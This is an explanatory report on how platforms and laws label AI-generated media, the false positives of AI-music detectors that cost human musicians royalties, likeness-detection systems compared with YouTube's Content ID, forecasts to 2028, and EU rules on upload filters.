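Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires providers, the companies that supply AI generators, to put machine-readable marks on their output, though platforms have read such marks inconsistently. Deployers, who use AI in a professional capacity, must disclose deepfakes visibly and must also disclose some AI-written text on matters of public interest. People who post for purely personal reasons are exempt, and plainly satirical or artistic work needs only a less intrusive disclosure.

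These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment gave generators already on the market until 2 December to add their marks. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine for not adding them at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The September upload test fell within this grace period, so a repeat might find marks on all the files. The platforms might still not read them, since Article 50 doesn't require platforms to label what others post. The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent markings only as one of the measures that very large platforms can take against systemic risks.

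The European Commission's guidelines of July 2026, as Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise them, define a deepfake broadly. An AI-generated image of a flooded street counts even if the street doesn't exist, because such a street plausibly could. Cropping, colour adjustment and minor technical corrections don't make a photograph AI-manipulated, but removing or inserting objects can. By that standard, Instagram was wrong about both of PetaPixel's photographs, because it labelled the one with a speck removed but not the one with a lamppost removed.

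A voluntary code of practice fills in the technical detail. According to Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, independent experts drew it up and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) reports that the code encourages metadata naming the AI system, the time of generation and, for altered content, the type of change. It also proposes a common EU icon, with a second layer of information about what the AI changed. That layer would have helped the photographer with the dust speck, if platforms had shown it. The Commission plans to review the code at least every two years.

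California's AI Transparency Act takes a similar approach, but also requires the makers of large generators to give the public a free tool for detecting content those generators produced. A 2025 amendment requires large platforms to start showing users provenance data in January 2027 and bars them from knowingly removing it. That ban addresses the losses in the upload test more directly than anything in Article 50.

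### Who controls the detectors, and who can object

Google decides who may check files for its SynthID watermark. In 2025 it offered access to trusted testers, and by September 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues could check files through Gemini. OpenAI runs a similar tool for its own images. Google has a good reason not to publish the decoder, because that would make attacks easier. But if a real photograph tests positive, the photographer depends on Google to find out why.

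Control over signed metadata is more spread out. Companies such as Nikon hold the signing keys and can get certificates revoked, certificate authorities vouch for those companies, and C2PA decides which authorities go on its list. A camera maker without a certificate from a listed authority can still sign its pictures, but validators won't treat the signatures as trusted. The platform decides how any of this affects the label viewers see.

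People whose human-made work receives an AI label have often had no way to appeal. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found only two platforms that offered them an appeal, Pinterest and Vimeo. European platform law gives users some further rights to challenge moderation decisions.

YouTube now lets creators remove labels added by its internal detection system, but not labels based on signals it considers more reliable, such as metadata. The distinction makes sense because a signed record deserves more weight than a classifier's guess. But the labels Meta mistakenly put on photographers' work in 2024 were based on accurate metadata, so under YouTube's rule the photographers would not have been able to remove them.

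Under its new rule, Meta notifies creators when it limits a post's reach. They can request a review if they think Meta has made a mistake, or declare that they used AI, which makes the post eligible for recommendations again. A photographer on a deadline may find it easier to say that AI made a real picture, and Meta would then have no way of knowing that its detector had been wrong.

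## Detecting AI-generated music and deciding who is paid

A musician whose work is wrongly labelled as AI can now lose royalties as well as an audience. On 4 December 2026 YouTube announced that it would exclude tracks made entirely by AI from its subscription payouts. Detectors are very good at recognising these tracks when they are unaltered, but do worse on edited songs and on songs that mix human and AI work. One detector flagged recordings from the early 1980s as AI-generated.

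### YouTube's payout rule

People who subscribe to YouTube Music or YouTube Premium pay into a shared pool, and YouTube divides part of it among the owners of the music they play. Diab wrote that excluding "fully AI" tracks "keeps more of what fans pay going to human artists". The excluded tracks can stay on YouTube and may still earn advertising money.

Suppose the pool is $1 million a month and covers 100 million plays, 2 million of them of AI tracks. Without the rule, each play earns one cent, and a singer with 100,000 plays gets $1,000. If YouTube instead divides the whole pool among the other 98 million plays, she gets about $1,020. But if YouTube mistakes her songs for AI, she gets nothing from the pool, and everyone else shares her $1,020. (Real licensing contracts are more complicated than this.)

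Musicians who use AI as an aid remain eligible. Diab told Flynn that using Lyria, Google's music generator, or a similar product "does not mean that you shouldn't earn revenue". A songwriter who asks an AI for chord suggestions should therefore remain eligible, while someone who types "sad country song" and uploads the result probably would not. The case of a poet who writes her own lyrics and has a generator compose and sing them is less clear. Flynn's article gives no definition that would settle it and mentions no way to appeal.

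YouTube identifies fully AI-generated tracks using its own technology, uploaders' disclosures and watermarks, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *YouTube says AI music was 'pulling money away from human artists'* (Constantin, 2026). Disclosure now costs uploaders money, which gives dishonest ones a new reason not to disclose. A watermark is better evidence, but it might come from a single AI-generated instrument in a song that people otherwise wrote and played.

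Creators can undo some of YouTube's AI labels with a click, but YouTube can hardly let musicians undo an exclusion that way, because fraudsters would do the same. A musician contesting an exclusion would probably need to supply evidence, and someone at YouTube would have to assess it.

### The case for exclusion

The best public figures on AI music come from Deezer, a French streaming service that has run its own detector since early 2025. The first two rows below come from Deezer (2025) and Deezer (2026), and the third comes from *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

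| Date | Fully AI tracks per day | Share of all deliveries | Other tracks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Over 50,000 | 34% | About 97,000 |
| June 2026 | Nearly 75,000 | 44% | About 95,000 |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | Up to about 90,000 on those days |

Human musicians are uploading about as much as before, and AI tracks account for nearly all the growth in uploads. Because the royalty pool is fixed each month, each paid play of an AI track lowers what everyone else earns. Someone with a generator can upload hundreds of songs in a day and profit even if each earns only a few dollars, while a band may spend weeks on one song.

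AI also makes it easier to hide fake streams. A fraudster who has bots play one song a million times is easy to spot. If he spreads those plays over 500 songs, each gets 2,000, which is plausible for a minor artist and above Spotify's 1,000-stream minimum for royalties. He can now generate those songs with AI, whereas before he needed songs that people had made. Wendel reports that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI tracks on Deezer in 2025 were fraudulent. Deezer doesn't pay for streams it recognises as fake, but excluding AI tracks altogether would also stop them from earning money from fake streams it misses.

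Some scammers collect royalties by putting fake songs on real bands' profiles, according to *Scammers have been inserting fake songs onto real artist's pages on Spotify* (Bonk, 2026). Many listeners also play AI music without knowing it. In a survey that Deezer commissioned, 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI music in their playlists, but Deezer's own data suggest that 57% of people have some (*Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, Wendel, 2026).

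These are good reasons to act, but the sums still look small. AI tracks draw only 1–3% of Deezer's streams. If 85% of those streams are fake and Deezer already refuses to pay for them, the rest make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams. Excluding those streams too would raise human musicians' income by less than half a percent. Diab told the Financial Times that AI music was pulling money away from human artists, but that the financial impact so far was not significant. The case for exclusion therefore depends mostly on the fraud that platforms miss and on future growth. According to one industry forecast, from a study in which Deezer took part, nearly 25% of creators' revenues will be at risk by 2028.

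### What happens to a flagged track

Platforms treat fully AI tracks quite differently.

| Platform | Can the track stay? | Does it earn subscription royalties? | Do recommendations include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Yes | No | Less often, if YouTube considers it low-quality |
| Deezer | Yes, unless it is linked to fraud or goes unplayed for six months | Yes, on genuine streams | No |
| Spotify | Yes | Yes, above the 1,000-stream minimum | With restrictions |
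| Tidal | No, from 9 December 2026 | No | No |

Deezer's policy is formally milder than YouTube's, since Deezer still pays for genuine plays. Wendel describes ending payment for tracks because they are AI-generated only as a possible future step. But Deezer removes tagged songs from its recommendations and editorial playlists, and by the end of 2026 users will also be able to hide them from their search results.

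PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* reports that in July Deezer also decided to delete fully AI tracks that nobody had played for at least six months. This is a sensible way to clear out junk, but it could also delete songs that Deezer tagged as AI by mistake. Without recommendations, an unknown singer whose song is wrongly tagged will struggle to find listeners, and after six months without a play the song could be deleted.

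### How many human tracks would Deezer tag by mistake?

Deezer's *Detect AI music*, a page selling the detector to other companies, gives a false positive rate below 0.01%. Schmahl, writing for Gearnews, explains that it wrongly flags fewer than one genuine recording in 10,000 and misses two AI tracks in 1,000. The number of human tracks it would wrongly tag in a year follows from these inputs:

| Input | Value | Status |
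|---|---|---|
| AI tracks per day, June 2026 | 75,000, or 44% of deliveries | Sourced |
| Human tracks per day | 95,000 | Calculated from the line above, assuming that every other track is human-made |
| Human tracks wrongly tagged | 0.01% | Sourced, as an upper limit |
| Uploads and error rate stay the same all year | – | Assumed |

The detector would wrongly tag at most about 3,500 human tracks a year (95,000 × 0.0001 × 365). On an average day, it would correctly tag about 74,850 AI tracks and wrongly tag nine or ten human ones, so its precision would be about 99.99%. This high precision would hurt musicians whose tracks are wrongly tagged, because a reviewer who knows that nearly every tag is right has little reason to believe a musician who objects.

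The estimate covers only new uploads. Deezer tagged 13.4 million AI tracks during 2025, and its total had passed 42 million by August 2026. The increase works out to nearly 120,000 tracks a day in 2026, well above the number arriving, so Deezer has probably been scanning older music as well. If it scanned 100 million older human recordings (an invented number), the same error rate would produce 10,000 mistakes.

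The 0.01% rate is also Deezer's own figure for a product it has licensed to others since January 2026. A rate of 1% would produce about 350,000 wrong tags a year instead of 3,500.

### Tests on edited and partly AI-made music

A 1% false positive rate is plausible for other detectors. The French music research institute Ircam gives a rate below 1% for the detector sold under its name. *The AI Music Arms Race*, a 2025 study, tested that detector on 150 human-made tracks, and it flagged seven (4.7%). These figures come from 凤凰网's *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. With only 150 tracks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 9%, but that whole range is above Ircam's figure. Ircam may have improved the detector since.

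The study also found that simple changes to a recording could change how the detectors classified it. When the researchers converted some tracks to a lower sampling rate, the detectors misclassified ones they had previously got right.

*Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026), two of whose authors work at Deezer, explains why detectors are so fragile. Generators leave faint, regular peaks in a song's frequencies, and the positions of the peaks depend on how the generator is built. Detectors that look for these peaks are almost perfect on unaltered tracks, but their performance collapses if someone changes the speed or pitch. For example, playing a song 5% faster moves a peak at 1,000 hertz to 1,050 and a peak at 10,000 hertz to 10,500. This stretches the pattern, so the detector no longer recognises it.

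They solve this by putting the frequencies on a logarithmic scale. Because log(1.05 × *f*) = log(*f*) + log(1.05), a 5% speed-up moves every peak by the same distance, so the pattern keeps its shape. The software slides one template along the scale until it fits, and how far it moves shows how much someone changed the speed. This prevents fraudsters from avoiding detection just by changing the speed, but they can try other edits.

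YouTube's rule requires a finer distinction than a search for traces of a generator can provide, because a human song with an AI-made backing track also contains those traces. *MUSEBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for music detectors, found that songs made jointly by people and AI substantially affected detectors' performance. A detector's score can't provide the distinction either, because it measures the software's confidence rather than how much of the song AI made. SubmitHub, whose detector many musicians and playlist curators use, says this about its own scores.

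In September 2026 a Chinese music platform automatically labelled a new song by the singer Huang Tingting "AI-assisted". Her studio said that people had written and sung it, and that AI had only helped process the audio late in the arrangement. The label was accurate, but listeners began to doubt that the song was hers. If a platform had treated the same traces of AI as proof that the track was entirely AI-generated, she could have lost her royalties too.

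### Musicians who had to prove they were human

The clearest false positives are recordings made before generative AI existed. In 2026 the German musician André Grafert, who records as Coloured Tears, released 23 covers of songs by the Swedish electronic band Twice a Man. SubmitHub's detector flagged all 23, although he said he had used no generative AI. A music PR agency then submitted Twice a Man's originals, recorded between 1982 and 1986. The detector flagged seven of them when the agency used audio from YouTube, but passed the same seven when it used audio from Spotify. SubmitHub blamed the low quality of the YouTube files. That is plausible, but it means a musician's result can depend on which copy someone tests.

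*False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* (Boisvert, 2026) reports that electronic music is wrongly flagged as AI-generated most often, because detectors react to drum machines, synthetic sounds and altered voices. An average error rate hides this difference between genres. For example, if electronic music made up a tenth of human-made uploads and received all the errors, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.01% of human-made uploads overall would wrongly flag 0.1% of the electronic music.

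Some musicians have run into trouble before their music reached a streaming service. Independent artists need a distributor to deliver their songs, and in April 2026 the distributor TuneCore questioned whether the metal band Zao had used AI on a new record. Zao published its recording sessions but, according to 凤凰网, couldn't reach a person who could explain the decision. The band considered releasing the record only on vinyl. TuneCore resolved the problem after Zao complained publicly.

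TuneCore rejected an album by the Jamaican singer Papa Michigan because it had found "indicators suggesting the use of generative AI tools" in one track. He appealed, said the song was entirely human and asked for a human moderator, but eventually dropped the song so he could release the album in August. Jamaica Gleaner's *‘AI false positive becoming more common in music’* (2026) also quotes Evon Mullings of the Jamaica Music Society, who says such rejections are increasingly common. He advises musicians to keep video of their sessions, screenshots of their editing software and the separate recording of each instrument.

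This is good advice, but it favours people who record in studios and keep their files. A singer who made a song on a borrowed laptop in 2016 may have only the finished track left. Listening to it won't show whether a person made it, since 97% of people in a Deezer survey failed to tell AI songs from a human one.

### Complaints from video creators

YouTube's action against mass-produced AI video has led to similar complaints. In January 2026 it closed 16 channels that together had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports that "faceless" creators, who make videos without appearing in them, believe the crackdown is hurting them too. They say YouTube now recommends videos with people on camera over faceless ones, even those made entirely by humans.

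The complaints are plausible but hard to verify, because a channel can lose views for many reasons and outsiders can't see how the recommendations work. YouTube has said that tackling low-quality AI content is one of its top priorities for the year. Speaking about music in December, Diab told Flynn that YouTube's philosophy was "not to de-platform or remove content entirely" but to set limits while new things grow. That may reassure a faceless creator that her channel won't be removed, but not that YouTube will keep recommending it.

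YouTube has also tested a survey in which viewers rate on a five-point scale whether a video is "AI slop". Creators worry that the ratings may be inaccurate and that Google may use them to train its own video models. The worry about accuracy seems justified. When the American musician Lee Neitzel asked 210 strangers what they thought of his new version of a song he had released in 2010, about 10% of the responses mentioned AI.

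### Who gains when a track is labelled AI

A wrong Content ID claim sends a video's income to one claimant, which made MediaMuv's fraud profitable. Wrongly finding that a song is AI-generated instead spreads its money over everyone else in the pool. Of the singer's $1,020, a record company with 30% of the plays would get about $306, and a rival with 0.1% would get about a dollar. Hardly anyone would go to the trouble of getting a particular song flagged for such small amounts.

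Large record companies generally gain from strict detection because they receive the largest shares of the royalties it frees up. Music executives lobbied YouTube for months to exclude fully AI songs, and pressed Spotify to do the same. Their interest is legitimate, since AI tracks take money from their artists. But they would also benefit from a looser threshold that catches more AI tracks while wrongly flagging the music of a few thousand unknown musicians.

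YouTube has little money at stake when it makes a mistake. If it pays out the same pool whether or not it excludes a track, a wrong exclusion costs it nothing directly, much like a wrong Content ID claim. For distributors, missing an AI track can cost more than wrongly rejecting a human one. In September Universal sued DistroKid, accusing it of distributing infringing recordings and low-quality AI material, which DistroKid denies. A musician whose single is wrongly rejected may lose a few hundred dollars, which is rarely worth a lawsuit. We should therefore expect distributors to err on the side of rejecting music.

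Someone who receives a Content ID claim can see who made it and dispute it. A musician whose song a platform has stopped recommending may never find out, and can't easily prove that a detector caused the drop in plays. If YouTube excluded her song from subscription payments without telling her, her advertising money would keep arriving, and she might blame the missing subscription money on a bad month.

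## Forecasts for likeness and provenance systems

The copyright record suggests that bad matching will cause only a minority of the wrong results in likeness and provenance systems. More will come from correct matches that people treat as proof of something else, such as missing permission or intent to deceive, and most of the people affected won't object. But the new systems differ from Content ID in ways that should prevent some of its worst failures, particularly fraud for money.

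The six forecasts below cover the period to the end of 2028 and are inferences from that record and the new systems' rules. Their probabilities are rough judgements and do not come from any source.

### Content ID and the newer systems compared

| | Content ID | Likeness detection | Watermarks and signed metadata | AI classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the software matches | Recordings, video and melodies | An enrolled person's face or, for participating artists, singing voice | A known signal or signature | Patterns learned from AI-made and human-made examples |
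| Who supplies the reference | Approved owners and firms acting for them | The person, who (for faces) also shows an ID | The maker of the generator, camera or editing tool | Whoever trains the model |
| What software cannot judge | Ownership, licences, fair use | Consent, satire, news value | Whether the content misleads anyone | How much of a mixed work people made |
| Who may claim | Approved owners and their firms | The person or a representative | Nobody; the platform acts | Nobody; the platform acts |
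| What a claimant gains | Usually the advertising money | Removal of the video | Nothing | Nothing directly; other musicians share an excluded track's royalties |
| What an error costs the uploader | Usually revenue | Audience and revenue | A false label and sometimes reach | A false label, reach or royalties |
| How the uploader contests it | A dispute that the claimant decides, then an appeal that can lead to a strike | A dispute on one of four grounds, with no strike | Often no way to do so | Varies; YouTube lets creators remove some labels |

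A Content ID claimant usually gets money, a likeness claimant gets a video removed, and nobody in particular profits from a wrong AI label. The newer systems therefore have no close equivalent to MediaMuv's fraud yet, although mistakes about context can happen in all three systems.

### Arguments for and against the comparison

YouTube writes that likeness detection "works similarly to Content ID". Diab, announcing the singing-voice tool, presented Content ID as the thinking behind it, because Content ID had turned one of the music industry's biggest worries into "a new way to get paid". That is a fair account of what Content ID did for record companies, but it omits the effects on uploaders.

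EFF uses the same comparison as a warning, arguing in 2024 that the NO FAKES Act would encourage platforms to adopt "replica filters" similar to Content ID. In June 2025 it added that copyright filters mistake one person's performance of a public-domain piece for another's, flag matches of a few seconds and often miss context. In a 2025 handout for creators, EFF predicted that the new filters would look for partial matches as well as exact copies. The bill doesn't require partial matching, because it defines a fingerprint so strictly, but a cautious platform might filter more than the law requires.

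Platforms would also find it harder to recognise a false notice about a likeness than one about a copyright, according to EFF (2025). In a recent copyright case, the musician Samantha Shokin lost her YouTube recording of "Bre Petrunko", a Bulgarian folk song in the public domain, to a complaint from Media Nov Records. Gault (2026) reports in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* that the company was about a year old and the recording was five. Anyone who compared the two dates would have had good reason to doubt the complaint, and the company later withdrew it, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels* (2026). Comparing dates would not help in the same way with a likeness notice, because a video's date doesn't show whether a senator agreed to appear in it.

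David Inserra of the Cato Institute expects more abuse under NO FAKES than under section 512. His *NO FAKES, Real Censorship* (2026) cites studies that found between 5% and 70% of section 512 reports to be false or improper. That range mostly reflects researchers counting different things in different places, so it can't be used to predict a rate for likeness notices, though even 5% would affect many videos.

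CCIA's *The Real Costs of the NO FAKES Act* (2025) similarly argues from the copyright figures that claims are easy to send and that uploaders rarely contest them, even when they would win. Its cost estimate is less convincing. It estimates that a small service with a million new files a month would spend $1.14 million a year, including $600,000 for an outside firm to do fingerprinting. A simple hash would probably meet the bill's requirements for a fraction of that. The other $540,000 is based on one upload in 200 bringing a notice, which seems very high for something as rare as an unlawful replica.

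The law professor Justin Hughes is more optimistic about the copyright model. In *NO FAKES Act*, written in 2024 about an earlier version of the bill, he says AI voices are repeating the early history of the internet, when music suffered first because songs were easier to copy than films. He thinks a takedown system like section 512's could do much to suppress the market for deceptive replicas. Critics tend to overlook that Content ID has found billions of copies that owners could never have found by hand. A singer with hundreds of clones needs the same kind of help.

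Rijo writes that Content ID claims and likeness claims have "almost nothing in common beyond their effect on a video", because software makes a Content ID claim while a person has to complain about a likeness. He is right about how the claims begin, and requiring a person to complain should prevent many errors. But the two systems share a weakness once a claim is made, because neither a match nor a complaint shows whether the use was lawful.

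Others think copyright is the wrong model for the law. Authors Alliance's *NO FAKES 2025* (2025) objects that the bill treats a person's likeness as property instead of protecting privacy or reputation. The distinction affects which remedy is appropriate, because someone humiliated by a deepfake probably doesn't want a licence fee.

### Where likeness and provenance differ from copyright

Likeness matching should avoid many of the errors in the Content ID audit, because a face belongs to one living person whose identity YouTube can check. A song may have a label, a publisher and several heirs, with different rights in different countries, and the recording doesn't show who they are. Faces also don't enter the public domain in America while staying protected in France, and a fraudster can't register a catalogue of 50,000 of them with a few forged contracts.

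The advantage shrinks once people can license their likenesses or leave them to heirs, as NO FAKES would allow. The bill would create ownership records for some of the most valuable faces and voices, and those records could be as badly kept as the ones in Content ID. YouTube's face tool avoids the problem for now because it requires a selfie video from the person being protected, so an estate can't enrol a dead actor.

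Another large difference is that a false likeness claim earns no money from YouTube. Anyone who files one must therefore want that particular video removed, which rules out most bulk fraud.

A missed intimate deepfake does far more harm than a missed copy of a song, so a simple count of errors can mislead. Suppose a platform gets 1,000 requests to remove intimate images, and 900 are valid. If it grants them all, it removes 100 lawful images. More careful review might save 60 of those but leave up 10 images of real victims, for a total of 50 mistakes instead of 100. But if leaving up a victim's image does 20 times as much harm as removing a lawful one, careful review does 240 units of harm (40 + 10 × 20), while granting every request does 100. A system that makes more wrong removals can therefore be better overall, at least for intimate images.

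Unlike Content ID, a watermark detector works without a list of owners, so a fraudster can't gain anything by registering a false name. Two people who check the same file with the same detector should also get the same result, though they may disagree about what it means.

### Forecast 1: most wrong likeness blocks will come from mistakes about permission and context

A likeness claim needs a complaint from the person or a representative, so most face-matching errors should never become claims. Mistakes about satire or an existing licence are harder to catch. Content ID's errors followed a similar pattern. Arnórsson and colleagues found that when a claim was wrong, the system had usually still identified the right work.

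Most of YouTube's removal criteria also concern something other than the match. Of the six factors listed in Music Business Worldwide's *You can now make takedown requests for AI-generated YouTube videos*, only one, whether viewers can uniquely identify the person, concerns who appears.

Politicians already disagree about such cases. According to Inserra, Senator Peter Welch argued in the committee debate on NO FAKES that the country needed the bill to stop an AI advertisement attacking Representative Becca Balint, because the advertisement "was not satire". People could agree that the advertisement showed Balint and that AI made it, but still disagree about whether it should stay up.

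Europe's right to be forgotten is a closer comparison than copyright. It lets people ask search engines to hide results about themselves, and Inserra cites Google's data as showing that around 50% of requests are improper. "Improper" may be too harsh, because a search engine can refuse an honest request when the public has an interest in the information. But mistaken identity probably explains few of the refusals, since most people know which results are about them.

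Lookalikes could prove this forecast wrong. With millions of enrolled faces, false matches could become common, and an editor clearing 200 of them in one afternoon may not look closely at each one. Singing voices are harder to judge, because even the artist may be unsure whether a faint backing vocal is a clone. The forecast has perhaps an 85% chance of holding for faces and a 65% chance for singing voices.

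YouTube could settle this by publishing a breakdown of successful disputes by ground. The forecast is wrong if more uploaders win by showing that the person isn't in the video than by showing consent, parody or public interest. This would be a demanding test of the forecast, since misidentification is easier to prove than parody.

### Forecast 2: fraud will grow where the prize is large and identity checks are weak

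Enrolling in likeness detection under a false name takes a convincing ID and a matching face on video, but complaining through YouTube's public form takes less. A 2024 copy of the form, YouTube's *YT privacy AI complaint*, has fields for a legal name, a country and an email address. It also lists "Co-worker/Friend" as an option for people reporting on someone else's behalf, although under its guidelines YouTube generally rejects complaints from co-workers. YouTube warns that false claims can lead to suspension, but a fraudster can open another account. In copyright, abuse was at least ten times as common on the public webform as on the more restricted removal tools.

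A false complaint can benefit the person who files it even though YouTube pays nothing for it. Suppose a sponsor pays a creator $2,000 for a video on condition that it stays up during the launch weekend. A competing creator who gets it blocked until Monday may win the next contract. A political campaign could gain more by getting an opponent's advertisement removed in the last week before an election. NO FAKES would add another weakness by letting people send takedown notices without showing identification.

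The enrolment checks have gaps too. YouTube describes them as a guard against abuse, and they should stop most casual impostors. However, any editor of an enrolled person's channel can file complaints on their behalf, so someone who steals an editor's password can do the same. A fraudster could also try to pass the selfie check with a deepfake.

There is about an 80% chance that abuse will be more common among likeness complaints from the public form than among those from enrolled people, and that it will increase wherever a successful complaint becomes more valuable. YouTube figures showing equal rates on both routes, or no increase after it added a more valuable remedy, would refute this. Abuse of likeness complaints may still be rare overall, because fraudsters who want a rival's video removed can already send a false copyright notice, which also brings a strike, and they may keep doing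 that.

### Forecast 3: few people will contest a wrong result

Likeness claims will probably attract more objections than Content ID claims, because they can block a whole video and don't carry a strike. But uploaders contest only about one in ten copyright removals, and even that is a much higher rate than for Content ID claims. Many people who receive a likeness claim won't object, because they have no signed consent form or don't care enough about a thirty-second comedy video to defend it.

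People will probably object even less often to wrong labels and lost recommendations, because some will never learn of them and others will find it quicker to say falsely that they used AI than to ask for a review.

Professional creators are the group most likely to make this forecast wrong. A blocked video can cost them a week's income, and they risk little by disputing the block. If they receive most of the claims, the share of recipients who object could be high.

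A low dispute rate alone wouldn't confirm the forecast. Suppose enrolled people make 1,000 likeness claims, 100 of them wrong, and uploaders dispute 50 of the wrong claims and none of the others. The dispute rate is only 5%, even though half the uploaders with a good case objected. To test the forecast, someone would have to take a random sample of claims, work out which were wrong, and see how many of those the uploaders disputed.

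On that measure, there is about a 75% chance that uploaders will contest fewer than a third of wrong likeness blocks, and about an 85% chance that they will contest fewer than a tenth of wrong AI labels and demotions. Larger shares in a random sample would refute these forecasts.

### Forecast 4: people with agents or staff will get the best protection

YouTube's likeness tool is free and open to almost any adult, so access is far more equal than it is for Content ID. The remaining inequality comes from the work that follows a match. A streamer who gets 300 matches a week and needs three minutes to watch and judge each one would spend 15 hours a week on review. An agency can give that job to a junior employee, but a streamer who works alone will probably check the ten most popular videos and ignore the rest. Major labels likewise got much better copyright coverage than independents, although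 some independents had chosen not to take part.

YouTube also worked with the agencies CAA, UTA, WME and Untitled Management to refine the tool for the people they represent. An actress may enrol before any fakes appear because her agent suggested it, but a teacher is more likely to enrol after a pupil has posted a cruel video of her, when it is too late for the tool to find it.

Mitch Glazier, the head of the RIAA, is more hopeful about the NO FAKES Act. He said in an AP story carried by MarketBeat that it would let people get unlawful deepfakes removed "without requiring anyone to hire lawyers or go to court". That is true of sending a notice, and most people will never need to send more than one. The teacher can report her video through the privacy form in a few minutes. If YouTube handles these reports well, the gap between her and the actress could be small.

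The forecast nevertheless has about an 80% chance of being right. Researchers could test it with enrolled volunteers, some with agents and some without. They would post harmless AI videos of each volunteer from unconnected accounts, without telling whoever reviews the matches. They would then record what share of each group's videos came down within a week. Similar shares in both groups would refute the forecast.

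### Forecast 5: a revenue option would multiply doubtful claims

At present, someone who finds a harmless AI video of herself has little reason to do anything. If YouTube adds the revenue option it told Axios it was considering, she will earn more by claiming the video than by leaving it alone.

Suppose a creator finds 200 AI videos of herself in a month. She asks YouTube to remove the 20 that advertise scams and archives the other 180, including 30 parodies and news reports. If each claim earned her even 75 cents, she would have a reason to claim all 200, as would an assistant she paid a percentage. Claims would rise tenfold, and doubtful claims would go from none to 30. Rightsholders choose to take the money in more than nine in ten Content ID claims, which suggests that many people would also claim videos of their likeness for money.

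Identity checks would limit fraud better than they did in copyright. Teran and Batista could have started another company if YouTube had closed MediaMuv's account, but a person can't enrol with a new face. YouTube could also pay claimants only when the uploader agrees to share revenue, which would prevent most of the doubtful claims. Some doubtful claims would also do less harm than a block, because a comedian who loses a few dollars to the senator she mocked can still reach her audience.

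If YouTube offers the option without requiring the uploader's agreement, there is about a 90% chance that the number of claims uploaders successfully dispute, per enrolled person, will at least double in the first year. The chance that YouTube will offer the option on those terms by the end of 2028 is closer to 50%.

### Forecast 6: people will read too much into AI marks, and into their absence

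A mark shows that a file passed through a particular tool, but viewers want to know whether they can believe the picture. They will tend to treat the mark as an answer to that question, much as Content ID treats a matching recording as a reason to pay whoever registered it. Meta did this when it labelled a beach photograph "Made with AI" because of a speck of dust, as did listeners who doubted that Huang Tingting had sung her own song.

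As labelling improves, people may more often mistake a missing label for a sign that a picture is trustworthy. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 realistic pictures come from AI, and that 10 of those are meant to deceive and carry no mark. If the platform labels 180 of the 190 harmless AI pictures, 820 pictures remain unlabelled, of which 20 come from AI. The chance that an unlabelled picture is AI-made falls from 20% to about 2.4%, but the chance that it is a deceptive AI picture rises slightly, from 1% to about 1.2%.

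Good design could reduce both mistakes. A label that reads "AI removed a small object" would mislead fewer people than "Made with AI". People may also see so many labels that they stop noticing them, as most of us have with cookie notices, and then read too little into them instead of too much.

There is about an 85% chance that AI labels on lightly edited photographs will make people doubt genuine pictures, and about a 75% chance that labelling some pictures will make people trust unlabelled fakes more. The second effect depends on viewers noticing that a label is missing. Researchers could test both predictions by showing one group a feed with AI labels and another group the same feed without them, then asking everyone which events really happened. The first prediction would be wrong if the labels didn't make people doubt genuine photographs with minor edits, and the second would be wrong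 if people who saw labels on some pictures didn't trust the unlabelled fakes more.

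## Rules that could limit the errors

Those forecasts assume that platforms keep roughly their present procedures, but European law has already changed some of those procedures. Platforms in the EU must explain why they blocked an upload, hear appeals and cooperate with outside reviewers, and German law requires them to keep some disputed uploads online. These rules help people who object but do little for those who never learn of an error or decide not to fight it, so the most promising proposals, such as random checks of claims, don't depend on a complaint.

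### Article 17 and the limit on filters

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive makes platforms such as YouTube liable for infringement in their users' uploads. A platform can avoid liability if it makes best efforts to get licences and to keep out works that rights holders have identified. It must also remove infringing copies quickly after a notice and try to stop people from uploading them again, a staydown duty that section 512 lacks. But under the same article, these efforts must not block lawful uploads, including quotation, criticism and parody.

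Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, to strike down the filtering duties because they threatened free expression. The court upheld them in *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022). It accepted that large platforms need filters, and *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022) notes that the court saw no valid alternative at the time. But the court also held that a filter that might not "distinguish adequately" between lawful and unlawful content would violate freedom of expression. Platforms don't have to block an upload if they would need to make their own legal assessment to know that it is unlawful.

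This seems to rule out automatic blocking in the cases where Content ID performs worst. A platform may automatically block a complete copy of a film, but a critic's review with twenty seconds of a song would need a person's judgement. EFF nevertheless expects platforms to rely on "error-prone upload filters", because they remain liable for infringing uploads they miss. Platforms do have an incentive to use these filters, since they usually lose nothing by wrongly blocking a review.

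Article 17 of the directive also requires rights holders to justify their requests and platforms to have people review decisions to block or remove content. These safeguards cover only blocks and removals, so the pianist whose Bach video now earns money for a label can't rely on them.

### Germany's rule for uploads that are probably lawful

Each EU country had to write Article 17 into its own law. *Implementation of Art. 17 DSM Directive into German National Law* (Waiblinger and Pukas, 2022) describes Germany's version, which has applied since August 2021. It requires platforms to keep "presumably authorised" uploads online until they have ruled on any complaint.

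An upload qualifies if it uses less than half of someone else's work and combines it with other material. The uploader must also either have used very little of the work or have flagged the use as lawful. "Very little" means at most 15 seconds of film or sound, 160 characters of text or a 125-kilobyte picture, for little or no commercial gain. A hobbyist's review with a ten-second clip therefore stays up automatically. If the clip lasts twenty seconds, the reviewer has to tick a box stating that the clip is, for example, a quotation. The record label can then complain, and the platform has a week to decide.

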